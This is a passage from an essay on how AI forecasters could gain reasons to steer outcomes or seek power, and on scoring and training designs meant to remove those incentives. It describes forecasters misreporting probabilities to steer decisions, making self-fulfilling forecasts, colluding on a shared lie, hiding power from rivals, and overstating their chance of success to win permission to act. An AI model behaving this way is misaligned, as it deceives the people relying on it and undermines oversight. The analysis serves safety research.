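so the chance of success must be more than about 55%. If the future questions were easier, and the forecaster could expect 0.8 on each without any extra control, it would need a chance of success above 88%. Developers could therefore make power-seeking less attractive by catching failed attempts, or by giving the forecaster work at which it can already score well.

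A commitment to honesty affects the same comparison by ruling out some methods. A refusal to lie might be enough to stop the employee's theft, because the plan depends on deception. It would restrain the forecaster less if an honest method, such as openly asking for data, were likely to work.

Carlsmith notes that much of the classic case for worrying about AI assumes a superintelligent system that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure would do little to deter such a system. If it rejects one method, it can probably find another it accepts, so even a slight preference for power could be enough to motivate a takeover. A forecaster that refused to deceive anyone but had that many options would probably find a way to gain power without deception.

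## Whether training produces a forecaster that uses its influence

A forecaster that chose every output to maximise its total score would have reasons to seek power, but developers don't give a forecaster a goal directly. They score its answers and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make better-scoring answers more likely. Steering, where the forecaster uses its answers to influence events, will persist only if the forecaster sometimes does it and the training method then reinforces it. On some kinds of questions, no training method can reinforce it.

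### Questions that already have answers

Suppose developers train the newspaper's forecaster on thousands of past questions, such as whether a particular bank suffered a run in 2023. They hide the answer, ask for a probability and score it. The outcome was settled before the forecaster answered, so forecasting 5% or 95% cannot change it. A forecaster that shaded its answers to influence readers would only lose points.

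Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models on past questions of this kind using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This training can't reward influence because the forecasts have none, even though people often associate reinforcement learning with AI systems that pursue goals in the world.

Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calls this "postdiction" and recommends it as an easy safety gain. Language models learn to write this way, by guessing the next word of a text that is already finished. Byrnes contrasts this with a train passenger who predicts at 8:00 that the train will arrive early. When it arrives late, the passenger works out what they should have predicted from what they knew at 8:00. The passenger is learning from a real prediction, which existed before the outcome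 and could in principle have affected it.

Whether training rewards a forecaster for its influence depends on which forecast the developers score. Suppose a newspaper prints the AI's forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of suffering a run, and this helps cause one. If the developers later reward the printed forecast for being right, its influence helped earn the reward. If they instead ask the forecaster again after the run, with the outcome hidden, and score the new answer, that answer can't have affected the run. Developers who reused published forecasts to save money would lose this protection, even if they kept the same questions and scoring rule.

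### Retraining on the forecaster's own effects

A forecaster that stays in use needs recent data, which will include events that its earlier forecasts influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. Developers publish a forecast, observe the probability that results, and train the forecaster to match that probability as if it were fixed. Then they publish the new forecast and repeat the process:

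next forecast = f(present forecast)

In the bank example, a first forecast below 60% leads to calm and one above 60% leads to panic. If the newspaper starts by printing a 30% chance of a run, its later forecasts are 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and 12.7%, and they continue towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and eventually approach 90%.

The scores don't affect which forecast retraining settles on. A retrained forecaster that started at 30% would end up near 10% even if the panic forecast scored better. But one that started at 61% would help to cause a run without preferring runs. Retraining therefore removes the preference but leaves the outcome to chance.

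Most developers train by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in whichever direction would improve the score. Under the quadratic score, the expected score changes with the forecast at the rate

4(f₁ − p₁) + f₁′ × (4p₁ − 2)

The first part pulls the forecast towards the true chance. The second part is the gain from making the outcome more predictable. Gradient descent on recorded outcomes follows only the first part, because it treats each outcome as fixed. At the honest 10% forecast, the first part is zero and training stops. The second part is −0.64, so a score-maximising forecaster would lower its forecast below 10%.

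Retraining always settles on a forecast if a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by at most some fixed amount smaller than one point, but otherwise it may not. In the social-distancing example, where every forecast is wrong, the forecaster would keep switching between high and low forecasts.

Retraining can also lead to the most predictable outcome without any search for it. In a comment on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy imagined a forecaster that names outcome A or outcome B each round. It names each one as often as it expects it to happen, and doesn't know that its forecasts have effects. A happens 99% of the time when the forecaster names A, and B always happens when it names B. B therefore happens slightly more often than the forecaster names it, so the forecaster learns to name B more. If developers retrained it each round to match the latest results, the share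 of A would halve about every 69 rounds. The forecaster would end up always naming B, because only then would its forecasts match the results.

Byrnes describes a similar drift in forecasts of share prices. Investors secretly watch a system's predictions, buy when it predicts a rise, and do nothing when it predicts a fall because they dislike betting against shares. Their purchases push prices up, so predicted rises come true more often than predicted falls, and the system gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy is to include the investors' behaviour in the system's data, so that it can learn why the prices rose.

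### Searching among possible forecasts

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to. The forecaster might search among possible forecasts, or generalise badly from past data to live use. Developers might also train it by something other than gradient descent, or they or markets might select among whole models.

A forecaster with an internal search considers several forecasts, estimates what would follow from publishing each one, and gives the one with the best expected score. Developers might build in this search, or training might produce it because search is useful for other tasks. Such a forecaster could steer events the first time anyone published its forecasts, even if every question in its training had been about the past. It would only need to know accurately how depositors react, which it could learn from past data.

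In an earlier post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes gave an example of how search could distort an answer. Developers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then give it journal articles about whichever material it names. Articles about pyrite are confusing, while those about hematite are clear. A system that judges each answer together with the text likely to follow might name hematite because the next articles would be easier to predict.

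A commenter called interstice objected that this would be a mistake in the system's reasoning. If an article about pyrite always follows the answer "pyrite", the fact that such articles are confusing is no evidence against pyrite. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a system that used rough shortcuts to compare scenarios might make the mistake anyway.

How a system turns its probabilities into an answer also matters. Suppose it gives pyrite a 60% chance, followed by one of 100 equally likely articles, and hematite a 40% chance, followed by one of ten. Each text about pyrite then has a probability of 0.6%, and each text about hematite 4%. A search for the single most probable text picks hematite, although the system gives pyrite a higher probability overall. As interstice pointed out, developers can avoid this by drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities.

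### Selection among whole models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a change of training method could lead a learner to influence its own future data. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the first number easier to predict in the next round.

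In the other test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the present round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that never does averages −0.5. Training rewarded only the present round, so it should have taught the learner not to cooperate.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Those that happened to cooperate had easier rounds later, so they scored well and the method copied them. The scoring had not changed, and each learner still trained only on the present round.

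Some learners failed even when selection took place after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation is correlated with good scores. The same correlation skewed Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much reward each action brings. With no selection among learners and no weight on future rewards, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Setting a forecaster's horizon to one question therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act as if only that question counts.

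Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work in a simulated news service, where the recommended articles changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. There, selection made the recommendations accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so testing weaker systems might not reveal it.

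The experiments used very small models, and Krueger and colleagues built the readers' changing interests into the simulation. They show how selection can reward influence, but they don't measure how much influence a real forecaster would gain. Selection could still reward influence if developers ran several forecasters on live questions and kept the ones with the best scores. Hudson notes that economic competition could also select for influence. If two newspapers' forecasters honestly printed different chances of a run, one 60% and the other 90%, the second would have the better expected score, and customers might prefer it for its accuracy.

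### Moving from past data to live use

A forecaster trained only on past questions has never had to account for its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that past data therefore doesn't determine whether it will consider the effects of its forecasts. The data gives it no reason to do so, but also no reason to ignore those effects, because it contains no case where the forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. Language models also learn from text in which people work out how others will react to their predictions, and a model might reason in the same way.

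Hubinger and colleagues consider several things a forecaster might do when its forecasts can affect the outcome. It could assume some typical forecast and work out people's reactions for only a few steps. It could also look for a self-fulfilling forecast, or for the forecast that would make the outcome easiest to predict. They don't assume that models will generally try to maximise accuracy, but they think it is plausible and would be dangerous. Developers can't distinguish these possibilities by testing the forecaster on past questions, because it would give the same answers in every case when its forecasts have no effect. They would have to test it in a setting where its forecasts changed the outcomes.

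Training that optimised each output alone would remove a motive for seeking power over later questions, but not the motive for causing a bank run. Hubinger and colleagues add that the separation between outputs can fail if developers split a long task into steps and feed each answer into the next question, because an early answer can then make later questions easier.

### Learning by trial and error

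Hudson warns about methods other than gradient descent, but some methods that use gradients also reward influence. A method can do so if it doesn't treat the outcome as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning that makes each forecast more or less likely according to the score it received. If the newspaper publishes a 9% forecast on some days and a 10% forecast on others, and the 9% forecasts score better because they calm depositors, this method reinforces them. Q-learning would do the same, and so would a search for the training settings that lead to the highest total score.

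Byrnes explains the difference by noting that backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, traces only the intended steps from the parameters to the score. If a forecaster happened to find a way to corrupt its own score through a fault in the computer's memory, backpropagation would be as likely to remove that behaviour as to keep it, whereas trial and error would keep it and improve it.

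Developers might train a forecaster by trial and error without recognising it. In the discussion of John_Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden imagined a team that lets a forecaster predict future events and scores the predictions once the outcomes are known. The team might think it was doing ordinary training on fixed data, although the forecaster could now change the data.

| How developers train the forecaster | Can a forecast's own effects enter its reward? |
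|---|---|
| Any method, using new answers to past questions | No, because the outcome came first |
| Gradient descent on live outcomes, treated as fixed | The effects change the data, but training doesn't reward the forecaster for causing them |
| Reinforcement learning on published forecasts | Yes |
| Selecting the forecasters or training settings with the best live scores | Yes, even if each forecaster trains by gradient descent |

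These answers cover only what training rewards. A forecaster trained by any of these methods could still steer events if it learned to search among forecasts, or if it began to consider its own influence in live use.

Even where training can reward steering, it may have trouble producing it. In the bank example, printing 9% instead of 10% raises the expected score by about 0.006, but whether a run happens changes the score on a single question by far more. Developers would need about 50,000 outcomes for each forecast to tell the two apart reliably by their average scores. They would need only about 335 for each to tell the best-scoring 100% forecast from the honest 10%, but few forecasters will ever see that many similar banks. Training would be more likely to produce a general habit that raises scores across many kinds of questions, such as making every forecast a little more extreme.

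### A forecaster with no model of itself

If steering requires a forecaster to recognise its own influence, developers might prevent steering by building a forecaster that doesn't know it exists. John_Maxwell thought that machine learning systems don't know they exist by default. A forecaster that tried to predict its own next forecast in detail would have to simulate itself, and the simulation would have to simulate itself in turn. The forecaster would either run out of computing power or fall back on a rough description of itself.

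Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. He argued that a forecaster that knew enough about itself would contain both machinery for making predictions and a description of that machinery. Using the same machinery to predict and to represent itself would be simpler, and would amount to recognising itself. John_Maxwell answered that having a mechanism doesn't mean knowing how it works, since people have brains but still need to study neuroscience. Hubinger thought this was the wrong comparison, because people know themselves well without understanding their brains, and the two did not settle the matter.

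A commenter called Bunthut won John_Maxwell's prize for showing how such a forecaster could go wrong. In Bunthut's example, the forecaster believes that a metal box on someone's desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The forecaster doesn't know that it is the box. The box's owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The forecaster reasons that this depends on how well the owner protects the records, which depends on the box's answer. Less secure records mean more paper and more paperclips, so the forecaster expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The box's answer would make that probability accurate, so the forecaster gives the same answer.

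This forecaster has report honesty and doesn't want paperclips, but it acts as if it wanted them, and each forecast confirms its belief about the box. If it instead believed that the box always gave the forecast that would bring the forecaster the most influence, it would act as if it were seeking power. The example includes no account of how the forecaster would come to hold such a strange belief.

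A much more ordinary belief could also lead to self-fulfilling forecasts. In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell considers a forecaster that has learned only that some system's forecasts always come true. It predicts the future by writing a story and revising it until it seems plausible. Suppose an important person in the story consults the accurate system and acts on its answer. If the system's forecast turns out wrong in the story, the story seems implausible, so the forecaster changes that forecast. This changes what the person does and therefore the outcome, so the forecaster keeps revising until the forecast fulfils itself. The accurate system could be the forecaster or a different machine.

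John_Maxwell later acknowledged that this wouldn't always happen, because fixing one part of the story might spoil another. But a self-fulfilling story would still be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it. Two forecasters that have no information about themselves could also reach a self-fulfilling forecast together if each kept receiving the other's latest predictions. A forecaster could therefore still make self-fulfilling forecasts without information about itself, although in none of these cases would it need to prefer the forecasts that bring it power.

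### How much influence forecasts have

The reward for steering depends on how much people react to forecasts. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a 2020 post, collects cases in which they seem to have reacted strongly. In the summer of 2014, a forecast put the possible number of Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. The eventual number was far lower, but people later credited the forecast with helping to trigger the international response. In another case, James Comey, who was director of the FBI during the 2016 election, acknowledged that his assumption that Hillary Clinton would win was a factor in his decision to tell Congress about a reopened investigation into her emails.

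Prediction markets can react to a poll within a day. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll, probably fake, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. A contract that paid $1 if she won fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The poll may also have encouraged Kid Rock to consider running.

None of these cases involved an AI forecaster, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the forecast or poll. But they suggest that influence varies greatly from one question to another. This matters because, when influence is weak, the gain from steering is roughly proportional to the square of the influence. For an event with an honest probability of 70%, the best dishonest forecast gains 0.01 points under the quadratic score if the event's true chance moves a quarter of the way towards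 the forecast, but only about 0.000008 points if it moves a hundredth of the way.

Reinforcement learning on live questions would be very unlikely to reinforce steering for a gain that small. It would be more likely to do so on questions where people react strongly to the forecast, such as whether a bank will suffer a run. A forecaster that searches among its possible forecasts wouldn't need trial and error, because it could calculate the gain from its information about people.

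## Ways of scoring and asking that remove the gain from influence

A forecaster that searches among its possible forecasts will influence the outcome whenever it can work out that doing so improves its score. Developers could try to remove this incentive by changing how they score forecasts or what they ask for. Some proposals remove the reward for a false report and others remove the reward for changing the outcome, but all of them leave the forecaster some uses for power.

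### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about an oracle. At least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. Their "counterfactual oracle" still has no reason to give that answer. After it has answered, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", in which case nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic checker waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

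R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer o with the true value F.

An answer that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because people only read answers whose reward is already zero. An erased answer can't affect anybody, so the oracle does best by honestly estimating what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This method gives even a forecaster that searches for the best score no reason to influence its readers, whereas training on past questions leaves open how a forecaster will behave in live use.

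The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody saw it, so it can be wrong once people do. In the bank example from earlier sections, suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if the newspaper printed no forecast. If the forecaster says 20% and the newspaper prints it, the true chance falls to 15.8%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap between forecast and outcome when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody saw, but not on the ones people saw.

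For warnings, this gap is useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, forecasts that lead them to prevent what is described. A regulator who hears that a bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody warns of it can act on that number even if doing so changes the chance. The same paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning. People would never have to throw away a real answer, but developers would need to control how the AI plans as well as how they score it.

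Real erasures depend on several conditions. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must still test the treatment after an erasure, or the checker has nothing to score. The checker must be impossible to manipulate. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might foresee this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence the erasure was meant to remove.

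Learning is slow too, because only erased answers are scored. If one answer in a hundred is erased, getting 7,000 scored examples takes 700,000 questions, although developers can put many questions to the oracle in one session and score them all after a single erasure. Conditions may also be unusual when nobody reads the answer. If a newspaper that prints a forecast every day leaves it out one day, the omission could itself alarm depositors.

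Within these limits, the method removes the gain from steering. It doesn't produce report honesty, since the printed number isn't meant to be accurate after publication, but it doesn't mislead readers who know which question the number answers. More data would still improve the forecaster's score, but the forecaster can't use its answers to get any, because the people who could supply the data only read answers that aren't scored. This protection depends on a short horizon. If later questions counted, an answer people read today could help the forecaster by making tomorrow's erased questions easier.

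Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. A forecaster that answers in whole percentages is close to this, since it has only 101 possible answers. The short list makes it hard to convey a persuasive message, but a single percentage can still cause a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using such an oracle where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

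### A forecast for each action

A forecast affects events through people's responses to it, so Hudson considers asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. For example, a regulator could ask how likely a bank is to survive under each measure the regulator might take.

This can make a correct forecast possible where none was before. In the social-distancing example, every unconditional forecast of infections was wrong, but two conditional forecasts can both be right, one of many infections without distancing and one of few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. The regulator's question would not meet this requirement if a newspaper printed the answers, because depositors would react to them too.

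Conditional forecasts also create a new reason to lie. Hudson explains it with an example from a paper on decision markets by Othman and Sandholm. Action 1 leads to the good outcome with 50% probability and action 2 with 25%. The person asking will take whichever action looks better, and will then score the forecast for that action with the logarithmic score. If the forecaster is honest, the person takes action 1 and the expected score is

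log 0.5 = −0.693

If the forecaster instead gives action 1 only a 20% chance and reports action 2 honestly, the person takes action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.562

The forecaster scores better because action 2 has a more predictable result, but the person's chance of the good outcome has halved. No later check will expose the lie, because nobody ever finds out what action 1 would have led to, and the forecast for action 2, the only one people can check, is perfectly accurate.

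In a medical example from the published version of Hudson's paper, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Certain patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster that gives a single number gets its best score by forecasting exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care. If doctors ask for two forecasts instead, the forecaster does best by forecasting 90% without the care and something even higher with it. The doctors then withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better), compared with 0.16 if it gave accurate forecasts and the patients got the care.

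Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can remove a lone forecaster's incentive to misreport if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the person using the forecasts always takes the action that looks best. Conditional questions on their own stop a forecaster from choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts, but they leave it with a motive to steer that person's decision and let it do so by misreporting.

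Each way around the result has a drawback. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that honest forecasts get the best expected score if the person sometimes chooses at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken, and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. With two actions, if the person takes the worse-looking one 1% of the time, the score for that action is multiplied by 100. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of its scores for both actions, whichever one it makes look better, so it gains nothing from misreporting or steering. But the person must be willing to take terrible actions now and then, and Hudson doubts that people could commit to this. Making those actions very rare would require enormous amounts of training data.

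Alternatively, the person can reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. The forecaster then gains most when the person takes the best action. But *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer as showing that the person can truthfully learn only the expected value of the recommended action, not the full forecast. Ordinary scoring still works if the report can't change what it is scored against. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives the example of a decision that people make before they read the report, though the forecast then can't help them make that decision.

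A forecaster can also regain influence if the descriptions of the actions are vague. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants but doesn't say what they would order. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which might lead the professor to order something cheap.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson gets around the impossibility result by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each one gives a forecast for every action and the person picks an action. When the outcome is in, forecaster i receives

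Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − average of s(pⱼ, o) over the other forecasters

Here pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the chosen action, o is the outcome, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The scores always add up to zero. A more predictable action helps every forecaster equally, so the benefit cancels out and no forecaster gains by getting that action chosen. A forecaster also can't change its rivals' forecasts, so it can improve its score only by making its own forecast more accurate.

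The person also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree, and in Hudson's main proof the person judges each action by the most favourable forecast anybody gives for it. Suppose two forecasters both say that action 1 has only a 20% chance of the good outcome. The person takes action 2, and both forecasters score zero. If one of them switches to the true 50%, the person takes action 1. Before the subtraction, the honest forecaster expects −0.693 and its rival expects −0.916, so the honest one expects to win by 0.223. If one forecaster instead overstates action 2 to get it chosen, the other can win by reporting the true 25%, because the person still goes by the exaggerated figure and takes action 2.

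A situation is therefore stable only if the person takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

Forecasts for the actions not taken are less reliable. The forecasters gain nothing by lying about them, but they also lose nothing by telling small lies. The person could give them a reason to be honest about every action by always choosing one on which they disagree. But if the forecasters made even slight errors, this would amount to choosing at random. It is safer to choose randomly among only the acceptable actions, which gives the forecasters a reason to be honest about all of those without any risk of a disastrous choice.

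A person choosing from a long list of actions can split it into two groups, ask for forecasts about each, keep the better group and repeat. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions, so people can describe each action in enough detail to leave a forecaster little room for influence.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose actions according to how good the forecasts made them look. Hudson deliberately rewarded the forecasters during training for influencing the user's choice.

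Without zero-sum scoring, the forecasters became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered the user towards actions that were easy to forecast. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing. When a forecast for an action was badly wrong, the forecaster had more reason to keep the user away from it, so the errors compounded. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's benefit kept rising.

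A second experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum training, which set two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other, reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it, but did no better when the two predictions were identical. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and how the user combined the forecasts. But these were tiny models in an invented world that they could influence only through their forecasts.

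*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the project, also applies the method to forecasts without conditions. One forecaster's answer is made public and the others stay hidden until the outcome is known. If any self-fulfilling forecasts exist, all the forecasters give the same one, but they have no preference about which. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% would all score zero, so the forecasters would no longer prefer a panic but would have no reason to prefer calm either.

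### Shared knowledge and collusion

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same beliefs. Suppose one of them knows nothing and gives every action a 50% chance, and the person averages the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the person takes action 1 and the two forecasters score the same. If it falsely gives action 1 a 20% chance, the averages are 35% for action 1 and 37.5% for action 2, so the person takes action 2. The informed forecaster then scores 0.131 higher, because the ignorant one can't benefit from a more predictable action. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a method that works when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists.

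Developers could give both roles to copies of the same model so that their beliefs match. But each copy must treat the other's answer as fixed, and how to ensure this is an open problem, according to Hudson's longer account. A copy that expected the other to always match its answer would expect a score of zero whatever it said, so the competition would give it no reason to be honest.

Zero-sum scoring makes it pointless for forecasters to collude for points, because one forecaster's gain is another's loss. It offers less protection if they want something else. Two forecasters that both wanted access to bank accounts could tell the same lie and still score zero, as they would if both were honest. The only threat to this arrangement is that either could gain 0.223 points by breaking it, and two copies of one model might trust each other not to do so.

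Competition also changes how much a forecaster gains from power. In the coin-flip example, a lone forecaster gained 40.5 points by making 100 future events 95% predictable. If its rival knows about this control, both benefit equally, so its advantage is zero. If the control is secret, the rival keeps answering 50% and the forecaster wins the full 40.5 points. A commenter on Hudson's account described a similar case, in which everyone else expects Bob to win an election, but one forecaster bribes him to drop out and bets on Alice. Hudson agreed that forecasters able to act in the world would have this incentive, but noted that by default they can only make predictions. A forecaster likewise gains nothing from records that its rival can also see, but gains from records that only it can see. Competition therefore removes the gain from open power but not from hidden power, which counts against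 the hope that honesty and restraint will go together.

### Scoring only the error

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecast for the chosen action was correct, but Boeken and colleagues show that even this forecast can be wrong. Their impossibility theorem covers any ordinary scoring rule under which some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, as long as nobody restricts how people respond to forecasts. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) illustrates this with the same 50% and 25% chances. If people take the harder-to-predict action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, an honest forecaster scores −0.25 on average under the Brier score with its sign reversed. A forecaster that says 40% for both actions gets the easier one chosen and scores −0.21 on average, although its forecast for that action is off by 15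 percentage points.

One of the remedies in Boeken and colleagues' 2025 paper combines a reward for good outcomes with a small reward for accuracy:

S = U + Δ × S′

U is the value of the outcome to the person, S′ is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. In the two-action example, suppose the good outcome is worth 1, the bad one is worth 0, and Δ is 0.2. If S′ is 1 minus the Brier score, an honest forecaster earns 0.65 on average, while one that gets action 2 chosen earns at most about 0.41. The accuracy reward is too small to give the forecaster a reason to promote a worse action, but it makes an honest forecast for the best action strictly better than a false one.

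This method removes misreporting about the chosen action. It doesn't remove steering, because it gives the forecaster a direct stake in what happens and relies on people to value outcomes correctly. If people rate the outcomes afterwards, the forecaster gains from anything that raises the rating, and Hudson mentions bribery and threats. This method leaves a broader motive for seeking power than any of the others, because a more powerful forecaster would be better able to produce highly rated outcomes or control the ratings.

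The other remedy is the penalty based on repeated outcomes, which measures how far a forecast was from the true probability and ignores how predictable the event was. Boeken and colleagues extend it to conditional forecasts by calculating it separately for each action people take, using at least two outcomes per action. The estimate can be very noisy and still reward honesty, because only its average matters. In the two-action example, the forecaster's expected penalty is zero if it is honest. It is also zero if the forecaster lies about action 1 and the person takes action 2, so the forecaster no longer gains from the lie but isn't penalised for it either. For the lie to be penalised on average, people would have to take both actions at least some of the time.

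This penalty also limits the value of data and control. A forecaster that knows the correct rate for a group of similar cases already has the best possible expected score, so it gains nothing from inspecting each bank's accounts or making bank runs more predictable. It would still gain from collecting enough data to find the rate. The method also can't score one-off events.

Boeken and colleagues also show that conditional forecasts can end the switching that retraining caused in the social-distancing example. If a forecaster predicts infections separately with and without distancing, and each policy has some chance of being adopted, one round of retraining on enough data gives the correct forecasts, and further rounds don't change them. This assumes that forecasts affect infections only through the policy, which Boeken and colleagues admit may be hard to justify in practice.

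### Honest forecasts that leave something out

All of these methods take the list of possible outcomes as given. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) shows that a poor list can mislead people even if every probability on it is honest. In its example, someone must decide whether to replace an old software system. The old system has a 25% chance of a minor failure and a 5% chance of a major one. For the new system, the chances are 5% and 20%, but it is also much more likely to exceed its target. With full information, the old system has a slightly higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45. If the forecast combines both kinds of failure and the person assumes that they are equally likely, the old system appears to be worth 7.1 and the new one about 7.8, so the person wrongly chooses the new one.

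No scoring rule can reliably get a lone forecaster to supply the right list, because the person can't tell when something important is missing. Hudson and colleagues therefore ask a second forecaster to split the first one's categories further. Both earn points for simplicity, but if the split changes the person's decision, the second wins a large bonus that is deducted from the first one's score. The first forecaster then does best by giving the shortest list for which no extra detail would change the decision. The scores add up to zero to discourage collusion.

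They tried this on two kinds of task. In one, a model had to reveal as few pixels of a handwritten digit as possible to a second model that identified it. After training, it revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the second model was right more than 98.5% of the time. In the other, language models chose tests to help a judge decide which of two programs was better. When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 5 for tests, it supplied nearly 14 on average. Prompts that explained the scoring led to fewer tests and more accurate judgements. Training on the scores reduced the number of tests for six of eight open models, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

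These results suggest that competition can bring out relevant facts as well as honest probabilities. This matters because a forecaster might hide a danger by leaving it out. Neither task gave the models a chance to gain power, and the competing forecasters were always the same model, so the problem of private information didn't arise.

### Rewards that come from outside the score

People may hand a forecaster power because of what it reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI that states its chance of succeeding at a task. The AI is scored for accuracy, and it also gets permission to act if the chance it states is high enough. Suppose people want to approve only AIs with at least a 60% chance of success, and the AI values permission as much as a 0.04 reduction in squared error. If people set the bar at 60%, an AI that expects a 45% chance will claim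 60%, because the lie raises its expected squared error by only 0.0225.

Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to set the bar at 80%. An AI that expects a 60% chance would lose exactly 0.04 in expected score by claiming 80%, and any AI that expects a lower chance would lose more than it gains from permission. The bar therefore lets through the right AIs, although those between 60% and 80% all exaggerate. People keep control over which AIs may act, but they don't get honest reports. To set the bar, they also need to know how much the AI values permission. In this example, no bar works if permission is worth more than 0.16, the expected loss from claiming certainty when the true chance is 60%. A forecaster with a long horizon could easily value it more, since control over 100 later questions was worth 40.5 points.

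A forecaster built from a language model may also seek influence for reasons unrelated to its score. It has learned from text by and about people, many of whom want money, status and authority, and it may have copied some of their drives. Most of the methods above work by making the forecaster indifferent, as far as its score goes, to what its forecasts bring about, so they do nothing to oppose such a drive. If honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score zero, even a slight preference for influence is enough to decide which one the forecaster gives. Further training on the same score wouldn't remove that preference, because acting on it doesn't lower the score.

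## The Scientist AI case for a forecaster with no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is a proposal for training a forecaster that has no preference for influence. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument that such training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster. Their argument is the fullest case so far that developers could build an AI that is honest and does not seek power.

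Under the proposal, developers rewrite the training text as a record of who said what. They then train the forecaster to work out what is true, and ordinary code outside the forecaster selects which of its answers to release.

### Learning from what people say without imitating them

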